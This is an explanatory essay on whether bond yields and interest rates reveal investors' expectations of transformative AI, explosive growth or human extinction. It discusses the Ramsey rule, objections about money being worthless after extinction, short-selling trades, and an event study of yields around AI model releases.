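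Even with the right sign, this is weak evidence about extinction. Many people would survive a nuclear war, and someone who expects to survive might still stop saving for fear that it would wipe out banks and pensions. The Gallup answers are also hard to take literally. A 50% chance over ten years is a hazard of 6.7% a year. If people had meant extinction, and investors had agreed, the Ramsey rule implies that the ten-year real rate would have been about seven percentage points higher. The United States had no inflation-linked bonds at the time, so there is no direct measure of that rate.

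### From these data to AI

Expected growth has never changed by nearly as much as transformative AI would require. To limit the influence of outliers, Chow and colleagues dropped observations in which expected GDP growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, although the coefficients kept the same signs when these observations were included. If expected growth rose by 29 percentage points, from 1% to 30%, real rates would rise by about 15 points using their average coefficient of 0.53, or by 5.5 points using the coefficient of 0.19 from nominal yields. Investors would notice either increase, but a line fitted to such small changes is a poor guide to which estimate is more accurate.

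For more modest accelerations, the size of the coefficient matters less than how much interest rates move for other reasons. If expected growth doubled from 2% to 4%, which would be remarkable in a rich country, a coefficient of 0.53 implies that the real rate would rise by about one percentage point. The US 30-year rate rose by about two points in 2022, probably for reasons that had little to do with AI.

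The mortality studies may understate how far people would cut their saving if they expected everyone to die. People who expect to die early may still save for their children, but extinction would leave no heirs. The people studied also live among others with normal life expectancies. Someone with Huntington's disease can borrow from, or sell a bond to, a person who expects to be alive in 30 years. If everyone expected extinction, there would be no such lender or buyer, and the interest rate itself would have to adjust.

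## Can a market price an event after which money is worthless?

Hurricane insurance costs more when hurricanes become likelier, so researchers can learn about the risk from the premiums. They could not learn about extinction risk this way, because insurance against human extinction could never pay out and would be worthless whether the chance of extinction was 1% or 99%. The same is true of a bet on extinction or a share in a company that would supposedly profit from it. Interest rates can still provide some information about whether investors fear extinction, although many people conclude that market prices may reveal only how much growth investors expect.

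### Early versions of the objection

The investor Peter Thiel argued in *The Optimistic Thought Experiment*, a 2008 essay for the Hoover Institution, that if the world ended, even gold coins in a locked chest would be worthless, because there would be nothing left to buy. Investors who prepare for the apocalypse miss good opportunities if it never comes and have nothing if it does. In a footnote, Thiel applies this to companies that sell catastrophe insurance. In a quiet year they keep the premiums, and after an attack like that of September 2001 they can raise prices by more than enough to cover their losses. After a surprise nuclear bomb, a government would probably bail them out or cancel the policies. Only a catastrophe that left no working market or government would ruin them, and then there might be nobody left to collect on the policies.

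An older version is a Wall Street story that the trader Art Cashin liked to tell. In the written version, *Cashin on the Cuban Missile Crisis / North Korea* (2017), Cashin is 18 and hears a rumour during the missile crisis that Russia has launched its rockets. He tries to sell shares, fails, and runs to a bar to tell his mentor, a trader known as Professor Jack. Jack tells him he should have bought, because "if you're wrong, the trade will never clear. We'll all be dead."

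The details vary between tellings. In the spoken version that Today in the Markets' *Remembering Art Cashin's most valuable stock market lessons* reprints from a book by Bob Pisani, the crisis has not yet begun, and Cashin, aged 19 or 20, is trying to place a $100 bet on a fall in prices. The punchline is the same in both versions. It makes sense for someone choosing between shares and cash to keep for next week, since shares and cash are equally worthless if the missiles are real.

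But money can also be spent now. Jack charged for his lessons in Scotch old fashioneds, and a drink tonight is worth having even if the world ends tomorrow. Fear of extinction therefore gives people a reason to prefer a drink tonight to either shares or next week's cash, though it gives them no reason to prefer the cash to the shares.

### Why the risk cancels out of relative prices

Andrews and Farboodi prove a general version of the first half of this. Finance theorists normally assume that the stochastic discount factor, M, is positive in every possible future. If M were zero in one of them, the state price there would also be zero, and investors could get a claim to money in that future for free, which should not be possible. Extinction is an exception because nobody would be alive to collect the money, so Andrews and Farboodi allow M to be zero in that case.

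Let p be the probability that extinction arrives by year T, and let Y be what an asset pays in that year. Its price today is

V(Y) = E[M·Y] = (1 − p) × E[M·Y | survival] + p × 0.

A second asset that pays Y′ in the same year has a price of the same form. Dividing one price by the other removes the factor (1 − p):

V(Y) / V(Y′) = E[M·Y | survival] / E[M·Y′ | survival].

The ratio depends on what investors expect if humanity survives, and p has dropped out of it.

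The table shows the earlier economy with extinction as a third possible outcome, alongside the ordinary and rich futures. Including extinction reduces the probability of each of those futures by the same proportion. The bond pays one unit after 30 years. The share pays once, at the same time, and its payment equals consumption per person, which is 2 units in the ordinary future and 20 in the rich one.

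| Chance of extinction within 30 years | Contract that pays only after extinction | Bond | Share | Share price ÷ bond price | Bond yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.410 | 1.00 | 2.44 | 3.0% |
| 10% | 0 | 0.369 | 0.90 | 2.44 | 3.4% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.205 | 0.50 | 2.44 | 5.4% |
| 90% | 0 | 0.041 | 0.10 | 2.44 | 11.2% |

Betting on survival doesn't solve the problem. A contract that pays one unit in 30 years if humanity still exists has the same payoff as a bond that pays one unit on that date, which also pays only if humanity survives, so the two would always trade at the same price.

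Thiel's advice to investors follows the same logic. Because investors cannot profit from the end of the world, he suggests asking which investments would do surprisingly well if the world stays more or less intact. This compares assets by what they pay in futures where the world survives, and only those futures determine the ratio.

The cancellation requires beliefs about the surviving futures to stay the same, and news about AI would probably change them. Suppose a 5% chance of extinction is taken entirely from the probability of an ordinary future. Survivors are then slightly more likely to be rich, and the ratio of the share price to the bond price rises from 2.44 to 2.47. A change in the ratio therefore means that something other than the chance of extinction has changed, while a steady ratio is compatible with a large change in that chance or none. Andrews and Farboodi use the ratio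 in this way, comparing ordinary and inflation-linked Treasury bonds to test whether a change in p alone could explain their results.

Both assets must also pay on the same date. With an extinction hazard of 1% a year, a ten-year bond loses about 10% of its value and a 30-year bond loses 26%, so the 30-year bond becomes 18% cheaper relative to the ten-year one. The relative price of an earlier and a later payment therefore depends on the risk of extinction. An interest rate is such a price, because it compares a payment today with one in the future.

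### Why the risk remains in interest rates

In the table, a 90% chance of extinction cuts the bond's price to a tenth of what it was. No asset has gained from this, but goods available today have become much more valuable relative to goods promised for later. If y₀ is the yield when nobody expects extinction, then the yield y when everybody gives it a probability p satisfies

1 + y = (1 + y₀) / (1 − p)^(1/T).

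The objection that money is worthless after extinction can be right about every insurance policy against extinction and still be wrong about interest rates. A bet on extinction can work if the sceptic pays first and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the world survives. Such a bet is a loan, and the larger sum includes interest.

Chow and colleagues offered "You can short the apocalypse" as one slogan for their post, aimed explicitly at Thiel. Their trade makes money when other investors become afraid and bond prices fall, so it can pay off while everyone is still alive. It fails if the fear never spreads, or spreads too late for anyone to use the profit.

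Inferring p from the yield is harder, because greater impatience or faster expected growth would also raise the yield. Comparing maturities helps a little. If people fear extinction only from the 2040s onwards, yields should rise only on bonds that mature after that, whereas ordinary impatience would raise yields at all maturities. But an expected growth explosion in the 2040s would produce the same pattern as fear of extinction, and a higher term premium could too. A high 30-year rate is therefore weak evidence that investors fear extinction, while a low one is better evidence that they don't, provided that people who fear extinction really do save less.

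### Would savers respond?

One commenter on Chow and colleagues' post doubted that markets can price human extinction, citing the card-game idea of "playing to your outs". A player who will lose unless the next card is an ace should play as if it will be an ace, because the play makes no difference otherwise. By the same reasoning, people should plan for futures in which humanity survives, because what they did with their savings won't matter if it doesn't.

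In the commenter's example, Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that the Earth will explode tomorrow. Bob offers her $1 million today for her $1.5 million holiday home, which she would hand over the day after tomorrow. By one calculation, Alice expects to give up only $750,000, so she comes out $250,000 ahead. By another, she gains nothing if the Earth explodes and loses $500,000 if it doesn't, so she should refuse.

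The two calculations make different assumptions about what Alice does with the money today. If she puts it in a drawer, she should refuse the deal, because she can use the money only in the future where the deal costs her $500,000. If she spends it tonight on things she enjoys, she gets the benefit in either case. In the saver's problem behind the Ramsey rule, the chance of survival multiplies the utility of future consumption but not of today's. "Playing to your outs" is therefore good advice for choosing between two investments, where everything at stake lies in the future, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much to invest.

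The commenter's instinct that a big party isn't worth $500,000 is reasonable. Marginal utility falls quickly for someone who tries to spend $1 million in an evening, which is why the rule compares small changes in spending. Alice might instead spend the money trying to prevent the explosion. That is also spending today, so if many people did it, interest rates would rise just as they would if everyone threw parties.

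A more serious problem is that people gain little by responding. A second commenter supposed that Alice has $5 million to last her 50 years, which lets her spend $100,000 a year at an interest rate of zero. She then learns of a 50% chance that the world will end in five years. With log utility, her best plan is to spend about $182,000 a year for five years and $91,000 a year after that if she is still alive. Switching to this plan barely raises her expected utility, and the commenter suspected that she wouldn't bother if borrowing cost her anything extra.

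The new plan is worth about as much to Alice as an extra $3,100 a year, which may be enough to get her attention. With a 10% chance of extinction, however, the best plan is to spend $110,000 a year at first and $99,000 later, and this is worth only about $50 a year more than doing nothing, so each household has almost no reason to act on its belief. The same belief should still move the bond market noticeably. If everyone tried to follow the plan, there would not be enough goods for them all to spend more at once, and the ten-year interest rate would have to rise by about 1.1 percentage points before they were content to go on spending $100,000.

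Chow and colleagues have a partial answer. They agree that rates would not react if everyone were short-sighted, but point to a 2022 model by Dupraz, Le Bihan and Matheron in which rates still reflect the future because financial markets are not short-sighted, even though households are. For rates to reflect expected extinction in this way, professional investors must have their own reason to trade on a belief in it.

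When people want to leave bequests, extinction risk reduces saving more than ordinary mortality risk does, because extinction leaves no heirs. The first commenter questioned the studies of education and life expectancy on the grounds that a person with a fatal illness may skip college and leave the money to relatives, so total saving need not fall. This objection does not apply to extinction. A parent who values her children's consumption as her own can ignore her personal risk of death when deciding how much to save, but not a risk to the whole family. In the simplest models, an extra percentage point of extinction hazard adds a percentage point to the interest rate whether or not people care about their heirs.

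Limits on borrowing matter more. Someone who has no savings and cannot get a loan cannot spend more today, however frightened she is. Chow and colleagues discuss a model without borrowing in which extinction risk still raises the interest rate, but everyone in it faces the same risk and knows it. The rate in that model depends on the "marginal saver", the person who most wants to save. If people disagree about the risk, that person will often be the one least worried about extinction. Half the population could then expect the end of the world without affecting the rate, as long as the other half were willing to hold all the bonds.

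Chow and colleagues estimated that private investors held about $17 trillion of US Treasury debt at the time of their post, too much for a small group of people unworried about extinction to absorb. Investors who fear extinction can also borrow bonds and sell them. But limits on borrowing and short selling give calmer investors more influence on prices, so bond prices will tend to reflect less fear than investors feel on average.

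### Does abundance make money worthless too?

A very rich society, like an extinct one, would have little use for an old bond, although the objection assumes that prices should reveal growth because investors can collect on it. If consumption grew by 30% a year for 30 years, people would consume 2,620 times as much as they do now. With log utility, $1,000 would then matter as little to them as 38 cents does today, and with a γ of 2 it would matter less than a thousandth as much as that.

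Andrews and Farboodi consider the extreme case of a post-scarcity economy, where everyone can consume without constraint. An extra unit of consumption is then worth nothing, so M is zero, just as it is after extinction. Their model includes a date after which asset holdings no longer affect anyone's utility, and bond prices depend on when people expect that date to arrive, not on how good or bad life is afterwards. Investors who were sure of paradise in 2050 would pay nothing for a 30-year bond, and neither would investors who were sure of extinction in 2050. So if bond prices cannot reflect extinction because money will be worthless, they cannot reflect sufficiently extreme abundance either.

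Short of that limit, growth can change the ratio of the share price to the bond price, while extinction cancels out of it. In the rich future of the table, a unit is worth only 0.05 units today, but the share pays 20 of them. The large payment makes up for the low value, so the rich future accounts for 20% of the share's price and only 2.4% of the bond's. After extinction a unit is worth nothing, and no payment is large enough to make up for that. If the chance of the rich future doubled to 40% and nobody expected extinction, the ratio would rise from 2.44 to 3.13.

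Chow and colleagues suggested creating assets that make use of this, such as bonds whose payments rise with GDP. The price of such a bond relative to an ordinary one would give some information about expected growth in the futures where humanity survives. It would give less if marginal utility falls quickly. With a γ of 2, the rich future also accounts for little of the share's price, only 2.4%, even though the share pays ten times as much there as in the ordinary future.

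People might also find new things to buy. Someone with a medieval king's income can now buy antibiotics and air travel, and future inventions may be worth even more to people who have everything that exists today. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* judged that new goods have historically slowed the fall in marginal utility considerably without reversing it. If new goods stopped marginal utility from falling, interest rates would respond to fear of extinction and not to expected growth, the reverse of what the objection claims.

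### Disasters that leave survivors

Investors who worry about AI may expect it to cause a depression, a war or mass unemployment, but not human extinction. Andrews and Farboodi distinguish extinction from such rare disasters, which the economist Robert Barro studied in a 2006 paper. Fear of such a disaster lowers interest rates, as in the earlier example of halved consumption.

How the two fears combine depends on how bad the disaster would be. Suppose that people give a survivable disaster a probability q, and that it would reduce consumption to a fraction b of what it would otherwise have been. If bonds pay in full, the two fears together multiply the price of a bond by

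1 − p + q × (b^(−γ) − 1).

Extinction risk p offsets disaster risk q when p equals q × (b^(−γ) − 1). The next table shows how many percentage points of extinction risk offset one percentage point of disaster risk.

| Loss of consumption in the disaster | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| 75% | 3 | 15 | 255 |

If γ is 2, for example, investors could believe there is a 15% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of a disaster that halves consumption, and bond yields would be the same as if they expected neither. At higher values of γ, a small perceived chance of disaster can offset the effect of almost any perceived chance of extinction. This offsetting weakens the inference from low rates more than the objection about worthless money does, because it applies even if every saver is far-sighted and free to borrow.

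The result assumes that the government pays its debts in full. If survivors received only a fraction R of what the bond promised, the price would be multiplied by 1 − p + q × (R × b^(−γ) − 1). When γ is 1 and the disaster halves both consumption and repayment, survivors value each unit twice as much but receive half as many, so fear of the disaster has no effect on the price. If they received nothing, the disaster would lower bond prices exactly as extinction does. Thiel's essay partly concerns such cases, because it defines a "secular apocalypse" as a world in which capitalism fails, which includes fascism and anarchy as well as the end of humanity. A Treasury bond might be worthless in all three, but people living under fascism or anarchy would still value food, land or weapons. Investors could therefore bid up the prices of these assets if they feared social collapse, but would have no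 reason to if they feared only extinction.

The Cuban missile crisis shows how share prices can help separate these fears. Burdekin and Siklos (2022) found a significant break in the US stock market on 23 October 1962, the day after President Kennedy's televised address about the missiles. The fall that day was smaller than earlier one-day falls that year, although the crisis stands out more when they look only at the largest and rarest losses. We can infer little from the size of the fall about how likely investors thought a nuclear war was, because they may have considered it unlikely or they may have reasoned like Professor Jack.

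Differences between companies are more informative. Chow and colleagues mention a study that found that shares in companies headquartered in likely Soviet target cities did worse during the crisis. Fear of extinction cannot explain this difference, because extinction would have ended every company's payments. At least some investors must have been thinking about a war that would destroy certain cities but leave shareholders elsewhere alive.

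## Could anyone profit by correcting the market before transformative AI arrives?

Prices contain good forecasts only if better-informed people can profit by trading on what they know. Someone who expects transformative AI in the 2030s, and thinks other investors have overlooked it, needs a way to profit from trades that push interest rates up. Chow and colleagues suggested several trades to readers with this belief. Many readers replied that the trades wouldn't be profitable, and that low rates were therefore weak evidence about when AI would arrive.

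### Spending and borrowing

The simplest response to short AI timelines is to spend more now. This is worthwhile whatever anyone else believes, but one person's spending doesn't move interest rates. Jakob (2023), in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, put the world's total assets at $500 trillion or more and its yearly saving at a quarter to a third of output. World output was then about $100 trillion, so a billionaire who spent an extra $100 million a year would have reduced global saving by less than 0.001%. Jakob estimated that tens of millions of people would have to save less for rates to change.

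Long-term borrowing is more attractive. The borrower gets the money now and expects that, by the time she has to repay it, she will be either dead or rich enough to repay it easily. As Chow and colleagues pointed out, this works even if extinction comes without warning. But lenders are hard to find. A commenter on their post observed that nobody offers unsecured loans for consumption or donations with most of the money due after 15 years or more, because most people who wanted one would default. Some student loans have similar terms.

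Homeowners can take out a 30-year mortgage. Carl Shulman, commenting on Jakob's post, said that investors he knew who expected transformative AI soon were attracted to cheap ones. But a mortgage borrower starts repaying immediately, and the payments on a $300,000 mortgage at 6% are about $1,800 a month. If the world ended after ten years, the borrower would have paid $216,000 and come out only $84,000 ahead.

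Chow and colleagues also suggested borrowing to fund AI safety work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for warning that AI is likely to kill everyone, commented on their post that he would not recommend this until timelines were blatantly shorter, long-term loans were available and there was something useful to do with the money.

### Selling bonds short

A professional investor would more likely bet on rising rates by selling long-term bonds short, which means selling borrowed bonds in the hope of buying them back more cheaply.

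Suppose an investor borrows a zero-coupon bond that pays $1,000 in 30 years. At a yield of 2%, she can sell it for $552. If the yield then jumps to 4%, the price falls 44% to $308, and she can buy the bond back for a profit of $244.

Traders often estimate such changes using a bond's duration, the approximate percentage by which its price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. This bond's duration is about 30 years, so a two-point rise should cut the price by about 60%. The actual fall is smaller because each further rise in the yield reduces the price by less. Chow and colleagues used this shortcut to estimate that the mistake would be worth $1 trillion. Privately held US Treasury debt had an average duration of about four years, so a three-point rise in rates would reduce its value by 12%, or about $2 trillion. They attributed roughly half of this to bonds with more than ten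 years left. No single trader could collect more than a small part of the $1 trillion.

For ordinary investors, Chow and colleagues suggested shorting LTPZ, a fund that holds long-term inflation-linked Treasury bonds, or buying a fund that shorts bonds. One such fund, TTT, aims for three times the opposite of the return on long-term Treasury bonds. They calculated that a three-percentage-point rise in rates would earn its owners 162%. They also mentioned that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had written publicly about shorting 30-year government bonds.

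The profit depends on when other investors change their minds. Suppose AI will make money worthless in exactly 15 years, through extinction or abundance. The short seller knows this, but the bond's yield stays at 2% until other investors begin to believe it, and then jumps to 4%. She earns 2% a year on the money from the sale and pays the bond's lender a yearly fee of 1% of its value.

| When other investors change their minds | Profit before fees | Profit after fees | Time left to spend it |
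|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | $244 | $244 | 15 years |
| After 10 years | $217 | $149 | 5 years |
| A week before the end | $188 | $76 | 1 week |
| Never | $0 | −$111 | None |

Her forecast about AI is correct in every row, but she makes useful money only if others agree with her early enough. If the end takes them by surprise, she has paid 15 years of fees and made nothing. Chow and colleagues acknowledged this risk but replied that anyone who refuses to bet because of it must believe both that AI will become dangerous very suddenly and that markets are very bad at forecasting.

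### The cost of waiting

Short sellers also have to keep their positions open until other investors change their minds. A broker holds the money from the sale and asks for a deposit to cover losses. If the yield on the 30-year bond fell from 2% to 1%, its price would rise to $742, and the short seller would lose $190. If she had deposited $200, she would have $10 left, and the broker would close the position unless she added more money. She could go bankrupt even if she was right about AI. Economists call obstacles like this limits to arbitrage.

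Borrowing fees can also be high. One investor who looked into shorting LTPZ after reading the post found that borrowing its shares had recently cost between 4% and 6.4% a year. The investor then spent nearly two months trying to bet on 2032 interest rates through futures, found nobody to trade with, and settled for 2029 contracts.

Funds such as TTT avoid the borrowing, but they reset their leverage every day, so they lose money when prices swing back and forth. If bonds fall by 10% one day and recover fully the next, such a fund gains 30% and then loses a third, ending 13% down. According to a commenter on Chow and colleagues' post, TTT had lost about 85% over the previous ten years.

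This commenter also doubted that a 162% gain was impressive if it took ten years. The commenter assumed equal chances of that gain and an 80% loss, and calculated a return of about 5% a year. The correct figure is lower, at 3.5% a year, because the average of the two outcomes is a 41% gain. Another commenter replied that the whole gain could come in a single year if rates rose quickly enough. The trade is therefore attractive mainly to people who think they know when other investors will change their minds.

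Yudkowsky argued that knowing about an event in advance is not enough to predict bond prices. He asked readers what they would have predicted for the price of LTPZ if they had known that the Covid-19 pandemic was coming. He didn't think anyone had foreseen the actual sequence, in which markets crashed, the Federal Reserve responded, share prices rose even more steeply than they had fallen, and inflation later soared. Some people did make a lot of money from the pandemic, but with simpler bets. Yudkowsky gave the example of Wei Dai, who had bet that investors would soon pay more for protection against falling share prices.

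Professional traders also have short horizons. A commenter who traded interest rates for a large hedge fund said that interest rate markets don't price in events more than one or two years ahead, even when everyone knows they are coming. Another said that nobody at the trading firm Jane Street would make a multi-year bet on interest rates with the firm's money, and that anyone who wanted to would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere.

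The hedge-fund trader added that if rates rose in anticipation of a growth surge ten years away, the higher rates would hurt the economy now, so the Federal Reserve would cut its policy rate and, if necessary, buy bonds. This could ruin a short seller. But if people wanted to save less, holding rates down would encourage even more spending and eventually cause inflation, which the Fed is also supposed to prevent. The Fed could therefore delay the rise for years, but not stop it permanently.

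### Will other investors agree in time?

A trader who plans to sell in two years still cares about the distant future if her buyers will care about it. Those buyers will care what the next buyers will pay, and so on until the event. Jakob argued that transformative AI breaks this chain. He imagined a machine that costs $1 to use and will one day pay out $100, plus compensation for the wait. Patient investors would pay about $99 for it today. But if the payout comes one day after transformative AI arrives, the money is worthless to whoever owns the machine then. Nobody should buy it the day before the payout, or the day before that, and so on back to today, so its value today is zero.

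Jakob concluded that a well-informed investor who expects transformative AI soon will not bet on it. She will spend a little more and perhaps take longer holidays, which will not move interest rates. He thought rates reflected the views of upper-middle-class consumers more than those of the best-informed investors.

The machine is a good description of a 30-year bond that matures after AI arrives. If investors reasoned as Jakob suggests, they would not want to own such bonds, so prices would fall and yields would rise, as Chow and colleagues predicted. His argument is stronger against short selling, because the broker holds the proceeds and the seller must wait for her profit. But an investor who already owns 30-year bonds can sell them and buy one-year bonds. She then gets her money back every year while she can still spend it, whether or not anyone else changes their mind. She gives up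 only the extra yield, if any, on the longer bonds.

Many large bondholders aren't free to trade on a forecast of transformative AI. Commenters on Chow and colleagues' post pointed out that pension funds hold long-term bonds to pay future pensions, and that a fund might be breaking the law if it ignored payments due after 2045 because it believed the world would probably have ended by then. Banks hold government bonds partly to satisfy capital rules. Hedge funds are freer, but they hold bonds because they expect prices to rise soon. Changes in long-term yields therefore depend on a smaller group of investors than the size of the bond market suggests.

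Yudkowsky objected for a related reason. Traders who foresee an event usually get paid once it has happened and everyone agrees that it has. A trader who correctly bets that AI will kill everyone won't live to collect, and she will be embarrassed and lose her job if she is wrong. In Yudkowsky's view, bond prices showed only that traders did not expect most people to become convinced, within the next few years, that they were about to die.

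Chow and colleagues replied that this "proves too much". Anyone who bets against a wrong price relies on others eventually noticing the mistake, so the same argument would rule out all such bets. This is a good reply if AI changes the world gradually, because sceptics would have to take notice of growth statistics and company profits, much as they did of mortgage defaults in 2008. It doesn't work if life is normal until everyone suddenly dies, because nothing would happen beforehand to persuade the sceptics. One commenter accepted Yudkowsky's logic for a sudden catastrophe but considered one unlikely, expecting faster growth and perhaps AI-enabled terrorism or war first. Low rates are therefore still evidence against a gradual transformation, but a sudden catastrophe could arrive without rates rising first.

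In a comment on Jakob's post, Caleb Maresca questioned whether money would become worthless in a world of abundance. Someone with a trillion dollars might still want a quadrillion, to buy a galaxy or gain political power. If so, investors would want to bet on higher rates the day before they rose, then the day before that, and this backward reasoning would hold. Jakob replied that this conflicts with Chow and colleagues' theory, in which rates rise only if extra money matters much less after AI arrives. He was right about profits that come after AI arrives, but profits that come earlier don't lose their value in this way.

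Joel Becker found Jakob's reasoning overcomplicated. He said that someone who sees transformative AI coming should expect people outside her own circle to see it too, and that after placing her bet she could help by publicizing her forecast.

### Who is paid to know, and how much money do they have?

Even if a bet on AI could make money, somebody would have to do the research, and a commenter on a companion post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish suggested that nobody has a reason to. The commenter argued that analysts who manage other people's money earn rewards for picking shares that go up. Some financial advisers would tell their clients to spend their savings if the world were obviously about to end, but, on this argument, nobody pays an analyst to find out whether the chance of that is 1% or 10%. The commenter said they knew little about the subject and believed the argument less strongly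 than they had stated it.

If investors raised their estimate of the chance of extinction within 30 years from 1% to 10%, the price of a 30-year zero-coupon bond would fall by 9%. A large bond fund could justify paying an analyst to predict a fall of that size. But the bond's yield would rise by only about a third of a percentage point, and 30-year real yields rose by more than that, half a point, between February and August 2026. An analyst who knew the true probability would therefore struggle to prove it from her trading results, and would find it hard to get paid for her knowledge.

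Analysts don't seem to have paid much attention to large growth effects either. In a later discussion under the forum post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a participant who had read every analyst report they could find said that none of the analysts had priced in artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly everything people can). The optimists expected something more like an extension of computers and the internet.

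Some investors took the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Chow and colleagues named Cathie Wood, an asset manager who expected artificial general intelligence within 6 to 12 years and thought it could raise growth to 30–50% a year. They also named Masayoshi Son, who had raised $100 billion for an investment fund on the basis that superintelligence would arrive by 2047.

Shulman thought there were too few such investors to set prices. In his comments on Jakob's post, he said they controlled tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, which was small compared with the semiconductor industry, let alone the bond market. A commenter on Chow and colleagues' post similarly estimated that less than $1 trillion was invested in the belief that such AI would arrive by the 2030s, and argued that if these investors pushed prices up, others with more money would sell to them. The commenter had seen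 this happen in betting markets on whether Donald Trump would overturn the 2020 election result, where well-informed bettors made money but partisan bettors kept the prices wrong for some time.

Chow and colleagues replied that government bond markets are far larger and more liquid than political betting sites, some of which cap individual stakes. They added that prices can move without much trading when investors learn something new. But this happens only when other investors accept the news, and Shulman argued that most did not. Bond prices can also be wrong for a while even when some people know better. Yudkowsky noted that a few traders foresaw the 2008 financial crisis and made fortunes, but had too little money to move the wider market beforehand.

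Shulman agreed with Jakob that interest rates are a bad indicator, but objected that people with short timelines can profit, since some had already made a lot of money investing in AI companies. Jakob accepted this and said his argument covered only the two outcomes in Chow and colleagues' definition, extinction and explosive growth that everyone shares.

Their two explanations for low rates have different implications. If too few investors believe in short timelines, low rates correctly show that most investors don't expect explosive growth, but the majority may be wrong. If believers have no reason to bet, rates could stay low even when well-informed investors expect explosive growth. Shulman based his explanation on talking to investors and reading their statements, which gives more direct evidence of their beliefs than interest rates do.

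### What happened to a short position opened in January 2023?

The 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. At that yield, a zero-coupon bond paying $1,000 of today's purchasing power in 30 years would have cost $621. By 20 August 2026, the bond would have had about 26 years left, and the 30-year real yield was 2.97% at that day's Treasury auction. At roughly that yield, the bond would have been worth $462. A short seller would have made $159 after inflation, or 26% of the original price, assuming she paid no fees and the interest on her proceeds kept up with inflation.

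More than a third of this profit came in the last six months. She would have been only about $102 ahead at the February 2026 auction yield. Fees like those for borrowing LTPZ shares would have cost her roughly $80 to $125 over the whole period, most of what she made. Ten-year real yields, which had also started at 1.6%, were still at 2.91% in early December 2026, so the position was very probably still in profit.

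TTT's owners did well at first. When US rates reached a 16-year high, a reader returned to the discussion to report that the fund was up more than 60%.

The profit is weak evidence that investors had begun to expect transformative AI. Government deficits, monetary policy and borrowing to build data centres could all have raised yields, and someone who shorted bonds because of deficits would have made the same money. Suppose an observer in January 2023 thought there was a 10% chance that investors would soon start to take transformative AI seriously, and that a rise in yields of this size was 60% likely if they did and 30% likely if they didn't. Seeing the rise should increase her estimate from 10% to 18%. Even if investors had started to take transformative AI seriously, they could still be wrong about it.

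The same trade would have done much better a year earlier. The 30-year real rate was −0.4% at the start of 2022, and a short position opened then would have gained about 44% of the bond's price by the end of the year. But ChatGPT came out only a month before the year ended, and Chow and colleagues themselves doubted that AI had much to do with the rise in rates.

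## How have bond yields moved when new AI models were released?

Yields have mostly fallen around the releases of new AI models, although the Ramsey rule predicts a rise if new models make investors expect faster growth or fear extinction. The evidence comes from event studies, which test whether prices move unusually around the dates of a certain kind of news. Real yields could have risen since January 2023 for many reasons, but AI is a more likely cause if yields move in the same direction around one AI release after another, and not at other times.

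Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major update to its flagship model. They chose these four companies because their models ranked near the top of Arena, a website where users compare models' answers, more consistently than other companies' models did. The list starts with ChatGPT and ends with GPT-5.2, and 16 of the 30 dates are in 2025.

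The researchers followed yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after it. On average, yields on US Treasury bonds fell by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. A fall of ten basis points raises the price of a 30-year zero-coupon bond by about 3%. Yields on inflation-protected Treasury bonds (TIPS) fell too, so lower expected inflation cannot be the whole explanation.

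Andrews had thought that growth expectations might rise around releases. In MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, he called the fall in yields "very, very surprising". The article describes an earlier version of the study, with 15 release dates from 2023 and 2024. It also mistakenly says that bond prices fell.

### Could the fall be luck?

A simple average across releases is hard to interpret because the windows overlap. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later, so the two windows have nearly all their trading days in common. Andrews and Farboodi therefore use a regression that shares out each day's change in yields among the releases around it:

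change in yield on day t = sum of α_j over all nearby releases + noise.

Here j is the number of trading days since a release (negative before it), and α_j is the typical change in yields on that day of the window. On 7 August 2025, GPT-5 was at day 0, Claude Opus 4.1 at day 2 and xAI's Grok 4 at day 21, so the regression models that day's change as α₀ + α₂ + α₂₁ plus noise. It finds the values of α that best fit the whole period. Adding them up from the start of the window gives the total effect of a release. This fully solves the problem only if every release has the same effect and the effects add up. Andrews and Farboodi accept that both assumptions may be false but prefer an imperfect correction to none.

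Yields also move a lot for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose a yield moves randomly by six basis points on a typical day. Over 30 trading days, it will typically move by about 33 basis points. Even the average move over 30 separate periods of this length will typically be about six basis points from zero, so an average fall of ten could be luck.

One of Andrews and Farboodi's two main checks is a permutation test, which reruns the regression 5,000 times on randomly chosen dates, keeping the number of dates in each year the same. If the real dates show a larger fall in yields than almost all the random ones, luck is an unlikely explanation. The test relies on release dates being as good as random within each year, which would be wrong if, for example, companies hurried to release models in response to one another.

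The time-shift test avoids this assumption. It keeps the real release dates and their spacing, and slides the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. But it requires daily changes in yields to follow the same statistical pattern throughout the period, which is questionable for years in which the Federal Reserve first raised rates and later cut them. It also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi had to leave out the eight releases after 7 July 2025.

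Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if releases had no effect and the test's assumptions held. Testing many maturities makes a low p-value more likely to occur by chance, so Andrews and Farboodi corrected for this. For windows of 15 trading days on either side of a release, the corrected p-value is 0.039 in the permutation test and 0.080 in the time-shift test. For windows of 30 days, the values are 0.132 and 0.150.

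Only the first of these passes the usual threshold of 0.05, and the second passes at 0.10. Neither 30-day result passes at 0.10, although Andrews and Farboodi prefer the longer window and their claim that yields stay lower for six weeks depends on it. They also note that anyone who wants a single p-value for both windows should double the smaller one, which gives 0.078 by permutation and 0.16 by time shift. The evidence from all the releases together is therefore suggestive at best.

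### Good and bad news about AI progress

A new model can be better or worse than people expected, and an average over all releases mixes the two. To separate them, Andrews and Farboodi used the forecasting website Metaculus, where more than 1,900 people had predicted when the first general AI system would arrive. To count as general, a single system must pass a demanding version of the Turing test, have general robotic abilities and do well on a set of knowledge tests.

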